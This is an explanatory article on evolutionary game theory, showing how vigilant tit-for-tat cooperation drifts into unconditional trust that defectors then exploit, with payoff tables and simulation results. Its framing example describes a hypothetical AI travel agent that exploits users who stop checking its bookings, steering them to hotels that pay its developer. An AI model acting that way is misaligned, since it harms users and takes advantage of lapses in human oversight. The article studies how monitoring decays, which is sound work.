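# How conditional trust drifts into unconditional trust, and how exploitative AI agents can profit

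## Conditional and unconditional trust, and the games used to study them

Conditional trust means cooperating with a partner only as long as the partner visibly cooperates in return, while unconditional trust means cooperating whatever the partner does, without checking. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy or inherit what works, describes how conditional trust can give way to unconditional trust and then to widespread cheating. Cooperators who watch their partners first drive out the cheats, because a cheat gains little from partners who soon stop cooperating. Once the cheats are gone, watching makes no difference to how anyone fares, and the habit fades. Cheats can then return and do well because the population has stopped watching for them.

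Conditional trust can become unconditional in online shopping. A seller of counterfeits struggles when buyers inspect every parcel, but after some years of genuine goods most buyers stop inspecting, and a seller who slips in a counterfeit gets away with it. The same can happen when someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to book business travel. At first the user compares each booking with the instructions. After fifty sound bookings, the user approves them unread, and an agent biased towards hotels that pay its developer a commission could cost the user money for a long time. Here, an agent counts as exploitative if it gains at a partner's expense when nobody monitors it, whether a developer designed it that way or training produced the tendency by accident.

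Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that seeing what a partner did is often not enough to know whether it was cooperative. Simple models leave this out, but it matters in both examples. A buyer can see that the parcel arrived without knowing whether the goods are real, and a user can see that the agent finished the task without knowing whether it served the user's preferences or some bias in its training data. Below, "monitoring" means finding out, which takes time, effort or money.

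### The games and the strategies

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns a reward R; if both defect, each earns a lower payoff P. A player who defects against a cooperator earns the highest payoff, T, and leaves the cooperator with the lowest, S, so T > R > P > S. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

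The donation game is a simplified prisoner's dilemma and the easiest version to calculate with. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Two cooperators each earn b − c, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c. With b = 3 and c = 1, those payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and −1.

In a single round, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate. Repeating the game provides a reason, because players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy is a rule for how to respond. If the same pair plays another round with probability w after every round, the expected number of rounds is r = 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average and w = 0.98 gives fifty.

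The argument relies mostly on four strategies. Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does the same but forgives a defection with a fixed probability.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes such strategies as lists of four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, both defected. ALLC is (1, 1, 1, 1), ALLD is (0, 0, 0, 0), TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) and GTFT is (1, x, 1, x), where x is the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. At x = 0 the strategy is TFT, and at x = 1 it is ALLC. Conditional and unconditional trust are therefore two ends of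 one scale, and a population can move along it through small changes in leniency.

Some leniency is useful when players occasionally defect by mistake. After one mistake, two TFT players keep retaliating against each other, whereas a forgiving player can end the cycle by cooperating. But too much leniency makes exploitation profitable. In a long game, a constant defector collects b from a GTFT player in a fraction x of the rounds, while two GTFT players each earn b − c in every round. Constant defection therefore earns less than mutual cooperation only if xb < b − c, or x < 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, x must be below two thirds.

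The table gives the total payoff to the strategy on the left over ten rounds, with b = 3, c = 1 and no mistakes.

| | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLD | 30 | 3 | 0 |

A lone defector among TFT players earns 3 from each of them, while they earn 20 from one another, so defection cannot spread. In general, this holds when r(b − c) > b, or equivalently when w > c/b. Among ALLC players, a lone defector earns 30 from each of them, while they still earn 20 from one another, so defection spreads. The ALLC and TFT rows differ only in the payoff against a defector, where TFT's vigilance earns it nine more points.

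### Imitation, mutation and neutral drift

Which strategy becomes common depends on how individuals change their strategies as well as on payoffs, so the models need an explicit rule for these changes. Nowak uses the same rule as Perret and colleagues. An individual who is about to update adopts a random strategy with a small probability μ, the mutation or exploration rate. Otherwise the individual picks someone else as a role model and copies that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the role model earns on average and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. If the two earn the same, the chance of copying is one half. At β = 1, the chance is 73% if the role model earns one point more and 27% if the role model earns one point less.

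The same logic applies when strategies are inherited. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces, with probability proportional to its success, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Most offspring resemble the parent, but a few are mutants. Successful strategies tend to spread under either rule, though in a finite population chance also affects which ones do.

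Luck matters most when strategies earn the same payoff, because their shares of the population then change by chance alone. Population geneticists call this neutral drift. In a population of N individuals where everyone plays TFT except one ALLC player, there are no defectors, so everyone cooperates in every round and earns the same payoff. If no further mutants appear, copying will eventually leave the whole population with a strategy that traces back to one original individual. Each of the N individuals is equally likely to be that one, since none has an advantage, so the ALLC player's strategy has a 1/N chance of taking over.

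Algebra leads to the same result. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* gives the takeover probability of a single mutant as 1/(1 + S), where S is a sum of N − 1 terms that each depend on payoff differences. When the differences are zero, every term equals 1, so S is N − 1 and the probability is 1/N.

In a population of 100 that is only a 1% chance, but an ALLC mutant that fails to take over does no damage, and mutants keep arriving. Many models assume that mutants arrive so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) describes this as a standard approach. It keeps the calculations manageable because the population is uniform most of the time and changes only when a mutant takes over. However, it assumes that people rarely try something new, and some results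 depend on that assumption.

García and Traulsen show drift in a population of 20 with a mutation probability of one in a thousand. The population spends a significant part of its time in mixtures of TFT and ALLC, where everyone cooperates. When the number of ALLC players rises high enough by chance, ALLD players invade. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, had found the full cycle in a similar model, from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD.

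García and Traulsen call this set of three strategies biased because it omits other rules that respond to the partner's last move, and they find that it overstates how much cooperation evolves. But the drift does not seem to result from using so few strategies. Nowak allowed any combination of the four probabilities, and much longer lists of probabilities for players who remember two rounds, and reports that populations playing the donation game typically lose cooperation through drift that makes reciprocators too lenient.

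### Trust as reduced monitoring

While a population drifts from TFT to ALLC, every player cooperates in every round. An observer who counted cooperative acts would therefore not detect the drift until defectors arrived. To be useful here, a measure of trust must detect the drift earlier.

Economists often study trust with an investment game, in which one player sends some money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. They use the amount sent as the measure of trust. Perret and colleagues object that this equates trust with cooperation, when trust is supposed to be one of the causes of cooperation. Psychological definitions avoid that confusion by treating trust as a belief that the partner is benevolent or honest, but researchers cannot reliably observe such a belief in a person or a language model.

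Perret and colleagues therefore treat trust as checking on a partner less, and measure it by what this saves. They take the idea from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way of coping with a future that holds far more possibilities than anyone could work through. In *Trust and Power*, a revised translation of work first published in German in 1968 and 1975, Luhmann (2017) argues that people could not act if they had to reckon with all of these possibilities, and that trust lets them "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". On this view, a buyer who no longer inspects parcels benefits because they have stopped calculating the risk of fakes, without having ruled them out.

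Philosophers with different starting points have also linked trust to less supervision. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) proposes a mathematical measure of trust as "anti-monitoring" and collects several of these accounts. Annette Baier wrote that trust involves economising on supervision and audits. In Mariarosaria Taddeo's model of trust between artificial agents, more trust goes with less effort spent on supervision. Loi and colleagues count behaviour as monitoring only if it uses the truster's time or other resources, such as three hours a week spent supervising a doctoral student. They include stepping in to correct problems as well as observing.

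Perret and colleagues include the cost of checking in the repeated game as ε, which a player pays each time they find out whether their partner cooperated. TFT players pay it every round, while ALLC and ALLD players never do. Intermediate strategies can monitor a partner until they have built up a good record, then check only occasionally.

A lack of monitoring does not always indicate trust, since ALLD players, who always defect, do not monitor either. Perret and colleagues therefore count only conditional strategies that reduce monitoring, so that trust has to begin with some evidence about the partner. Loi and colleagues require that the truster rely on the partner and expect a good result. Neither condition fully excludes users who skip the check because they are tired or do not know how to perform it. Such users may expect a good result without feeling particularly confident in the machine.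 Their reason for skipping the check matters less for who gets exploited, since a dishonest seller or a skewed AI agent profits either way, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy.

### Three ways vigilance can fade

Vigilance is the disposition to monitor and respond to what one finds. It can decline through chance, selection or habituation, which are easy to confuse because all three lead to less checking.

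Chance drift, the process described above, can occur even when monitoring doesn't lower payoffs and no one's psychology changes. It requires only a finite population in which watchful and unwatchful cooperators do equally well, which is the case when there are no defectors. Once some defectors appear, TFT players again have an advantage over ALLC players, but whether TFT players recover depends on how many of them are left.

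When monitoring is costly, selection can favor ALLC players over TFT players. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and charges TFT players a small cost, ε, for interpreting the partner's last move. Let x now stand for the share of defectors in the population. TFT players then earn 3 − ε − 2x per round on average, and ALLC players earn 3 − 3x. The difference is x − ε, so TFT players earn more only while the share of defectors is larger than ε. Once TFT players have driven the share of defectors below ε, they start to lose ground to ALLC players. If ε is 0.1, this happens when fewer than one player in ten is a defector.

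Toupo and colleagues exclude drift from their model by treating the population as infinitely large, so that chance averages out. When monitoring is free, the model almost always settles at some mixture of TFT and ALLC, with defectors extinct. If monitoring reduces a player's payoff at all, the mixture moves steadily towards ALLC, and without mutation defectors eventually take over. Mistakes can have the same effect, because a mistaken defection that an ALLC player would overlook can start a long run of retaliation between two TFT players. Reducing the payoff lost to monitoring weakens this kind of selection but does nothing against drift, which erodes vigilance even when monitoring is free.

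Habituation happens within one person, without copying others, and can occur even if the payoffs stay the same. Someone who has checked an assistant's work many times and found nothing wrong checks less. This may be partly sensible, because a long record without errors is evidence of reliability. It becomes complacency when people monitor an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Perret and colleagues mention an experiment with a repeated investment game in which people monitored less when information about the partner cost money, and less in later rounds than in earlier ones. The response to price matches an assumption of the selection models. The decline over time is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either sensible learning that the partner is reliable or a lapse in attention.

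Different kinds of evidence support the three explanations. The case for drift rests on proofs and simulations. Drift would be hard to observe among real people, because a researcher would have to show that those who monitored and those who did not fared equally well while monitoring declined. The selection argument is also mathematical, but experimenters can vary its central quantity by charging people more or less for each check. Habituation has to be studied through laboratory studies and workplace records, because individuals in these evolutionary models keep a fixed rule until copying or mutation replaces it. If a company's staff approve more and more of an AI agent's work unread, any of the three could be responsible. It helps to know whether the same employees are checking less than they used to, or whether careful reviewers have been replaced by colleagues who never checked much.

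## The mathematics of drift and invasion

Drift from TFT to ALLC does no harm at first, because everyone still cooperates. It becomes dangerous once so many players have stopped responding to defection that a newcomer who always defects would earn more than the existing players. The earlier example, with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 10 rounds on average, shows where that point lies. The table repeats the payoffs from that example and adds their formulas.

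| | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | r(b − c) = 20 | r(b − c) = 20 | −rc = −10 |
| TFT | r(b − c) = 20 | r(b − c) = 20 | −c = −1 |
| ALLD | rb = 30 | b = 3 | 0 |

### The invasion threshold

Suppose a share x of a large population plays ALLC, the rest play TFT, and there are no defectors. Each player then earns 20 from every pairing, so x can drift.

Now a single ALLD player arrives. It meets an ALLC player with probability x and earns 30, or meets a TFT player with probability 1 − x and earns 3. Its average payoff is 30x + 3(1 − x), or 3 + 27x. The cooperators still earn 20, apart from their very rare meetings with the newcomer. Defection therefore pays when 3 + 27x > 20, which means x > 17/27, or about 63%. In general, the threshold is

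x* = (r(b − c) − b) / ((r − 1)b).

The threshold for unconditional trust is much lower in short relationships than in long ones. It is 33% with two rounds on average, 58% with five, and 66% with fifty. As r grows, the threshold approaches (b − c)/b, which is two thirds here. That is also the limit on how forgiving a GTFT player can be in a long game. The two limits agree because a constant defector earns the same whether two thirds of its partners always forgive or every partner forgives two thirds of the time. The threshold also rises with the benefit of cooperation. Over ten rounds, with c still at 1, it is 44% if b = 2 and 78% if b = 5.

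In a population of 100 that starts with one ALLC player, drift has about a 1.6% chance of raising the number of ALLC players to 63 before it falls to zero. Copying between equally successful strategies is as likely to raise the number as to lower it, so the expected number stays at one. The probability p of reaching 63 first therefore satisfies 63p = 1.

### When an invasion burns out and when it ends cooperation

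Defectors can invade a population above the threshold, but cooperation does not necessarily collapse when they do. If y is the share of ALLD players, TFT players earn 20 − 21y on average and ALLC players earn 20 − 30y. The gap, 9y, grows with the share of defectors, so an invasion restores the advantage of being vigilant.

TFT spreads when its payoff exceeds the population average, which is 20 − 20y − 18yz. The difference between the two is y(18z − 1), so with any defectors present, TFT spreads if z is above 1/18, or about 5.6%, and declines if z is below it. In general, this second threshold is c/((r − 1)(b − c)), and it does not depend on how the rest of the population divides between ALLC and ALLD.

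In the replicator equation, the standard model for very large populations, each strategy's growth rate is proportional to its payoff minus the population average. If 70% of the population in this model plays ALLC when a few defectors enter, the defectors' share rises to just under 4% and then falls back towards zero, leaving ALLC at about 54%. If 90% plays ALLC, defectors reach nearly 80% of the population before TFT players drive them out, and almost everyone then plays TFT. If more than 17/18 (about 94%) plays ALLC, there are too few TFT players to drive out the defectors, and ALLD takes over.

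In this example, then, cheating breaks out and restores vigilance in the range from 63% to 94%, with losses that rise steeply with the number of players who had stopped watching. A finite population is less predictable because the last few TFT players may disappear by chance during the outbreak, even if their share would have recovered in the replicator equation.

### How tit-for-tat returns

In a population of defectors, a lone TFT player loses 1 to each partner in the opening round and gains nothing afterwards. To have an advantage, TFT players need enough others like them to cooperate with. Their share of a large population must exceed the same 1/18. In a population of 100, they need seven players, because nobody plays against themselves. With six or fewer, they are at a disadvantage and can multiply only by luck.

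Under the copying rule from the first section, the formula 1/(1 + S) gives the probability that a single TFT player's strategy takes over a population of 99 defectors. With a selection intensity of β = 0.1, this probability is about 4.7%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. At β = 1 it falls to about 0.5%, because players copy the better earner more reliably and TFT's small initial disadvantage becomes harder to overcome.

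*Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* applies a more general rule, the one-third law, to the same three strategies. When selection is weak and the population is large, a mutant strategy is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if it needs less than a third of the population to gain an advantage. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT meets this condition once games last more than 2.5 rounds on average.

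The reverse invasion is far harder. At β = 0.1, a lone ALLD player has practically no chance of taking over a population of 99 TFT players, but about a 64% chance of taking over a population of 99 ALLC players. This difference determines the direction of the cycle.

### The cycle in finite populations

Imhof and colleagues studied the cycle with a Moran process in which offspring occasionally mutate into one of the other two strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) adopts this set-up and lists its details: ten rounds per game, payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and a small payoff deduction for TFT players because they must remember their partner's last move. Because of that deduction, the model does not isolate pure drift.

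Imhof and colleagues found that the population kept cycling between strategies. More surprisingly, it could spend almost all of its time at TFT, averaged over many cycles. A theorist working with an infinitely large population would normally expect evolution to settle at ALLD, because ALLD is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that every other strategy earns less against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself.

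The running example, which has no such cost, helps explain this. Suppose again that mutants are rare enough to appear one at a time, and that each is equally likely to play either of the other two strategies. The takeover probabilities then determine how much time the population spends at each strategy. The table gives the results for β = 0.1.

| Population size | Time at TFT | Time at ALLC | Time at ALLD |
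|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 100% |

In a population of 100, TFT lasts a long time because only drift can end it, and only one ALLC mutant in a hundred takes over. ALLC lasts a very short time because most ALLD mutants take over. ALLD falls in between, since about one TFT mutant in twenty-one takes over. TFT can therefore have a high average even though cooperation repeatedly collapses, because the population spends the most time at TFT as it cycles through all three strategies.

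The advantage disappears in large populations. Drift out of TFT slows only in proportion to 1/N, but returning from ALLD becomes harder much faster, because the number of TFT players must reach 57 by chance in a population of 1,000, and 557 in a population of 10,000, before selection helps them. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, prove that this contrast holds for a broad class of imitation rules. One neutral strategy replaces another with a probability of about 1/N, while the chance of displacing a strict Nash equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Applying their results to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a few simple strategies, they find cooperation most of the time if the population is neither too small nor too large.

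Raising the selection intensity β to 1 in the population of 100 reduces the time at TFT to 35% and increases the time at ALLD to 65%. The finding that TFT dominates the average is therefore much more fragile than the finding that the population cycles.

Cycles can also arise without rare takeovers. Bladon and colleagues studied cases in which an infinite population would spiral in towards a steady mixture of the three strategies. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep pushing the mixture away from that point, and each disturbance starts another turn of the spiral, so the population keeps oscillating irregularly between cooperation and defection. They derived the typical frequency and strength of these oscillations for large but finite populations and compared four rules for how individuals replace one another.

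The cycle also runs in the same direction regardless of which kind of mutation is allowed. Toupo and colleagues modeled an infinite population where TFT carries a cost, and allowed only one kind of mutation at a time, such as from TFT to ALLC or from ALLD to ALLC. For each of the six possible kinds, some combination of cost and mutation rate produced stable cycles, and all of these cycles ran in the same direction.

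### How mistakes turn drift into selection

So far, players have always carried out the move they intended. If they sometimes defect by accident, TFT and ALLC no longer earn the same, even without any defectors.

When two TFT players play a very long game with rare mistakes, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting. The next mistake either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection, which lasts until someone cooperates by accident. Over time, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, so each cooperates only half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns an average of 1 point per round, compared with 2 under uninterrupted cooperation. But if an ALLC player accidentally defects against a TFT player, the TFT player retaliates once and then returns to cooperation, so both earn almost 2.

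A lone ALLC player in a TFT population therefore earns about twice as much as everyone else. With some defectors present, the average payoff per round is 2(x + z) − y for ALLC players and 2x + z for TFT players. The difference is z − y, so with these values of b and c, selection favours ALLC over TFT whenever TFT players outnumber defectors, as they do once TFT has succeeded.

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) quantified the resulting cycle in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. They modelled a population of 100 with rare mutations and occasional mistakes. Players used one of the four fixed rules that depend only on the partner's last move: TFT, ALLC, ALLD and a rule that does the opposite of that move. A single TFT player took over a population of defectors with a probability of 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant. ALLC then easily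 invaded TFT, and ALLD quickly replaced ALLC.

In the long run, the population spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. Baek and colleagues explain this by counting how many mutants each invasion needs. Two TFT players are needed to gain an advantage among defectors, because a single one only matches their payoff in a very long game. A single ALLC player can gain an advantage among TFT players, and a single ALLD player can do so among ALLC players. ALLD remained the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection.

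This average is much bleaker than the one Imhof and colleagues reported, although the order of the cycle is the same. Mistakes weaken TFT in two ways. They let ALLC replace it by selection as well as by drift, and they halve what TFT players earn from each other when they are trying to displace defectors. More forgiving strategies can avoid part of this loss. When Baek and colleagues allowed players to respond with intermediate probabilities, cooperation became more common as long as its cost was low, because players could now use GTFT.

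### Why no strategy is permanently safe

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why no alternative to TFT can end the cycle when the game continues with high enough probability and players can use any rule. The result relies on four definitions of stability. Below, E(A, B) is the payoff to strategy A against strategy B.

- A strategy S is a **Nash equilibrium** if no mutant M does better against S than S does against itself, so that E(S, S) ≥ E(M, S) for every M.
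- S is **evolutionarily stable** if it outperforms every rare mutant. For each M, either E(S, S) > E(M, S), or the two are equal and E(S, M) > E(M, M).
- S is **neutrally stable** if it does at least as well as every rare mutant. The definition is the same except that the last comparison becomes E(S, M) ≥ E(M, M).
- S is **robust against indirect invasion** if it is neutrally stable and no series of neutral mutants can open the way to a mutant that does better.

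TFT illustrates the differences. It earns 20 against itself, while ALLD earns 3 against it, so ALLD cannot invade directly. ALLC also earns 20 against TFT, so the second comparison is needed. Both TFT and ALLC earn 20 against ALLC, so TFT is neutrally stable against ALLC but not evolutionarily stable. It is also not robust against indirect invasion, because ALLD can invade once ALLC has drifted above 63%.

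García and van Veelen report that the repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria and infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, but no strategy that is evolutionarily stable or robust against indirect invasion. This is because any two players experience only one of the many ways their game could go. When two TFT players meet and make no mistakes, neither ever defects, so neither ever uses the instruction to retaliate. A mutant can lose that instruction without changing its payoff. The same is true of any strategy that sustains cooperation by threatening to punish defection, however elaborate the threat. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, and a mutant without it earns just as much. Once such mutants are common, a strategy that defects can profit by exploiting them.

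Indirect invasion can create cooperation as well as destroy it, because members of a population of defectors never find out how a partner would respond to cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Against ALLD, it always defects and earns the same as ALLD does, so it can spread by drift. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about a tenth of the population. It loses about 2 points against a constant defector but earns 17 against suspicious tit-for-tat, because it overlooks the opening defection and the two cooperate from then on.

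Computer scientists often represent strategies as small state machines, and in this form a single mutation can turn TFT into ALLC. The TFT machine has one state in which it cooperates and another in which it defects, and it moves from the first to the second when its partner defects. If a mutation redirects that transition back to the cooperating state, the machine never defects again and so behaves like ALLC.

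### From Boyd and Lorberbaum to the simulations

The idea that one mutant can help another invade goes back to Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum, who argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that involves no chance, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their argument used tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats is neutral in a population of TFT players. But if mutation keeps a few suspicious players around, tit-for-two-tats earns 17 from each of them over ten rounds, while TFT earns only 10 because it and the suspicious player take turns defecting. Selection then favours the more lenient strategy. Lorberbaum extended the claim to strategies that involve chance in a 1994 paper. García and van Veelen credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with the general result that no strategy is evolutionarily stable.

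Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a related conclusion in the early 1990s by simulating populations with many levels of leniency. A few TFT-like players let cooperation spread among defectors, but more generous players then replaced the TFT-like ones.

Cycles had already appeared in simulations by Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made TFT famous. He gave players a memory of three rounds, which allows 2^70 different strategies, and let populations of 20 evolve for 50 to 150 generations. TFT-like strategies were common, but García and van Veelen point out that cooperation also collapsed into defection and recovered, even in such short runs. Kristian Lindgren found similar cycles with memories of up to five rounds in runs of up to 90,000 generations. Longer runs matter because a simulation that stops soon after cooperation emerges cannot show whether it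 lasts.

García and van Veelen tested whether simulations with an open-ended set of strategies agree with the theory. They wrote one algorithm to detect when a population moves from one prevalent strategy to another, despite the noise from constant mutation, and a second to check whether each prevalent strategy is a Nash equilibrium. As the theory predicts, populations moved between Nash equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They conclude that cleverer players would probably not stop the cycling, since the theorem places no limit on how sophisticated a strategy may be. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how players explore new strategies than on how clever they are.

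Mistakes complicate the theorem because it depends on instructions that players never use, and players who make mistakes occasionally use all of them. Boyd later showed that mistakes can make some strategies evolutionarily stable, provided that their response to every possible history is strictly the best one. TFT does not meet this condition, as its feuds show. Strategies that do are only weakly protected if mistakes are rare. A mutant that has lost the ability to retaliate then does worse only in the few games where that ability matters, and in a finite population such a small disadvantage barely slows drift.

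### How much depends on the modelling choices

The order of the cycle is largely the same across different payoffs, copying rules and kinds of mutation. The share of time a population spends cooperating varies much more, from nearly all to almost none in the examples above.

The choice of strategies can bias that figure. García and Traulsen warn against using the model of Imhof and colleagues to explain why cooperation evolved, because two of its three strategies are cooperative. If selection is so weak that payoffs barely matter, each strategy is present about a third of the time, and the population appears to cooperate two thirds of the time whether or not reciprocity works. When they add the missing strategies that depend on the partner's last move, one of them, which cooperates once and then always defects, can become as common as ALLD. They still consider the three-strategy model a good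 illustration of the cycles, but want researchers to check such results against a fuller set of strategies.

The models also do not predict how long a real decline in vigilance would take, because their unit of time is one player reconsidering a strategy. In a population of 100 under the copying rule used here, when a single ALLC player's strategy spreads by drift to the whole population, each person reconsiders about 200 times on average before the spread is complete. That takes more than sixteen years if people reconsider monthly and under seven months if they do so daily. A threshold such as 63% also depends on the model's assumptions, including random pairing and that players learn accurately what each partner did without losing any payoff. The calculation changes if monitoring lowers payoffs or if mutation rates are high enough to keep several strategies present at once.

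García and Traulsen also warn that when someone designs a set of strategies for artificial agents, cooperation that is stable against every strategy in the model may break down if an agent with a different internal architecture deviates in a way the model left out. They think commercial agents' algorithms are unlikely to become fully transparent, so a designer may not know which deviations to include.

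## What preserves conditional strategies in evolving populations

TFT and ALLC players earn the same only when there are no defectors. If a share d of the population keeps defecting, TFT players earn d·c·(r − 1) more per game than ALLC players. In the running example, the difference is 0.45 points if 5% of the population defects and 0.09 points if 1% does.

These advantages look negligible next to the roughly 19 points per game that cooperators earn in such a population, but they can slow drift a great deal. Suppose 100 cooperators copy one another under the rule from the first section, and one plays ALLC while the rest play TFT. Without defectors, ALLC has a 1% chance of taking over. At a selection intensity of β = 0.1, that chance falls to about 0.6% if defectors make up a steady 1% of the population, and to about 0.05% if they make up 5%. At β = 1, it is about one in 86,000 even if defectors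 make up only 1%.

This protection lowers the average TFT player's payoff by about one point per game when 5% of the population defects. It also requires new defectors to keep appearing, because a defector among TFT players earns far less than they do and imitation soon removes it. New defectors can appear because players experiment, outsiders arrive, or individuals differ in lasting ways.

### Frequent exploration

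Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak studied experimentation in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. Their players, usually 100 or 200, play an endlessly repeated donation game with b = 1. Each player has a reactive strategy, which sets one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and another after the partner defects. Every player updates in each generation under the copying rule from the first section, with β = 10. The simulations ran for at least a billion updates at each setting.

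At a mutation rate of 100%, everyone chooses at random and players cooperate exactly half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops almost to zero, then jumps to nearly 100% when the mutation rate is around 10%, and falls back towards zero when it is around 0.01%. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first drop the "valley" and the stretch of high cooperation the "hump". In populations of 100, mutation rates of 1% to 3% work best for reactive strategies, and rates of 3% to 5% work best for strategies that respond to both players' last moves. At these rates, cooperation can flourish even when its benefit is less than twice its cost. When mutation is very rare, there is hardly any cooperation at such low benefits.

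To explain the pattern, they reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT strategy that forgives one defection in ten, with c set to 0.7. If each strategy makes up a third of the population, ALLD players earn about 0.37 per round, GTFT players 0.18 and ALLC players −0.03. Defectors do best because they have so many ALLC players to exploit. This accounts for the valley, where exploration still produces many ALLC players but payoffs have begun to influence who copies whom.

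At lower exploration rates, selection keeps ALLC players scarce and GTFT can spread. GTFT players have an advantage in a population of defectors once they make up a little over a quarter of it, and exploration keeps adding more of them. Once they dominate, exploration also keeps adding defectors, whose presence makes GTFT players do better than ALLC players. With 100 players, GTFT predominates at exploration rates between roughly 2.5% and 6%, and about 90% of moves are cooperative. Below 0.4%, nearly all players defect nearly all the time.

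Much of the trouble at low mutation rates comes from ALLC, as two variations show. When Tkadlec and colleagues removed ALLC, the valley and the hump disappeared. When they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though mutation now produced defectors twice as often as reciprocators.

They also proved results for large populations in which mutants appear one at a time. With only ALLD and GTFT available, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating if GTFT's probability of forgiving a defection is below (1 − c)/(1 + c), and nearly all its time defecting if it is above. At c = 0.7 the limit is about 18%, so GTFT wins if it forgives 10% of defections. If ALLC is added, the population spends nearly all its time at ALLD, however unforgiving GTFT is. As in the earlier calculations with TFT, escaping from ALLD becomes harder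 much faster than drifting out of reciprocity does as the population grows.

Occasional bad behaviour can support vigilance even when no one adopts it as a strategy. In a further set of simulations, players kept their strategies but occasionally used a random one for a single game. The valley and the hump remained, although the gain in cooperation was smaller, especially when cooperating meant giving up more payoff. Planting deliberate failures to keep human reviewers alert relies on the same idea.

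Tkadlec and colleagues consider frequent exploration realistic. They cite experiments in which people tried new strategies far more often than the rare-mutation models allow.

### Larger populations

Nowak extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. Tkadlec and colleagues had every player play every other player, which becomes slow to compute beyond a few hundred players. In Nowak's simulations, each player picks one random partner per generation. Explorers also choose new strategies differently. Each probability in a new strategy has a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, so explorers often try nearly deterministic strategies such as TFT.

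The results for 100 players resemble the earlier ones, but larger populations cooperate much more. In a donation game where the cost is about 95% of the benefit, players who remember two rounds reached 54% of the maximum payoff in the median population of 100 players, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. These percentages are also cooperation rates, because each act of cooperation adds the same amount, the benefit minus the cost, to the players' combined payoff. Remembering one round is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, and a second matters mainly in other games, such as those where players do best by taking turns.

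Nowak also measured how long cooperation lasts. A population enters the cooperative state when its average payoff rises above 90% of the maximum and leaves it when the average falls below 70%. It enters the defective state when the average falls below 10% and leaves it when the average rises above 30%. With 1,000 players who remember one round, a cost of 95% of the benefit and β = 100, the population spent more than 90% of the time in the cooperative state at every exploration rate from 0.03% to 4%. At higher rates, random choices begin to overwhelm selection.

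High cooperation can result from long cooperative spells or short defecting ones, and the balance depends on population size. At β = 10, when exploration is very rare, defecting spells last about 270,000 generations in populations of 100 and about 80,000 in populations of 1,000. They shrink to a few hundred generations at an exploration rate of about 0.5%. More exploration also shortens cooperative spells in populations of 100, but in populations of 1,000 these spells are longest at an exploration rate of about 0.03%. They then last around 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when exploration is very rare.

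This qualifies Tkadlec and colleagues' explanation for populations of 100. They argued that exploration both breaks up defection and protects reciprocators from drifting into leniency. Nowak's measurements for that size show only the first effect, so exploration seems to help small populations regain reciprocators rather than keep them. The comparison is inexact because Nowak used a higher cost and a wider range of strategies than the three-strategy model did. The protective effect does appear at 1,000 players, where a varied mixture of strategies slows the drift towards leniency, although leniency still usually ends cooperation.

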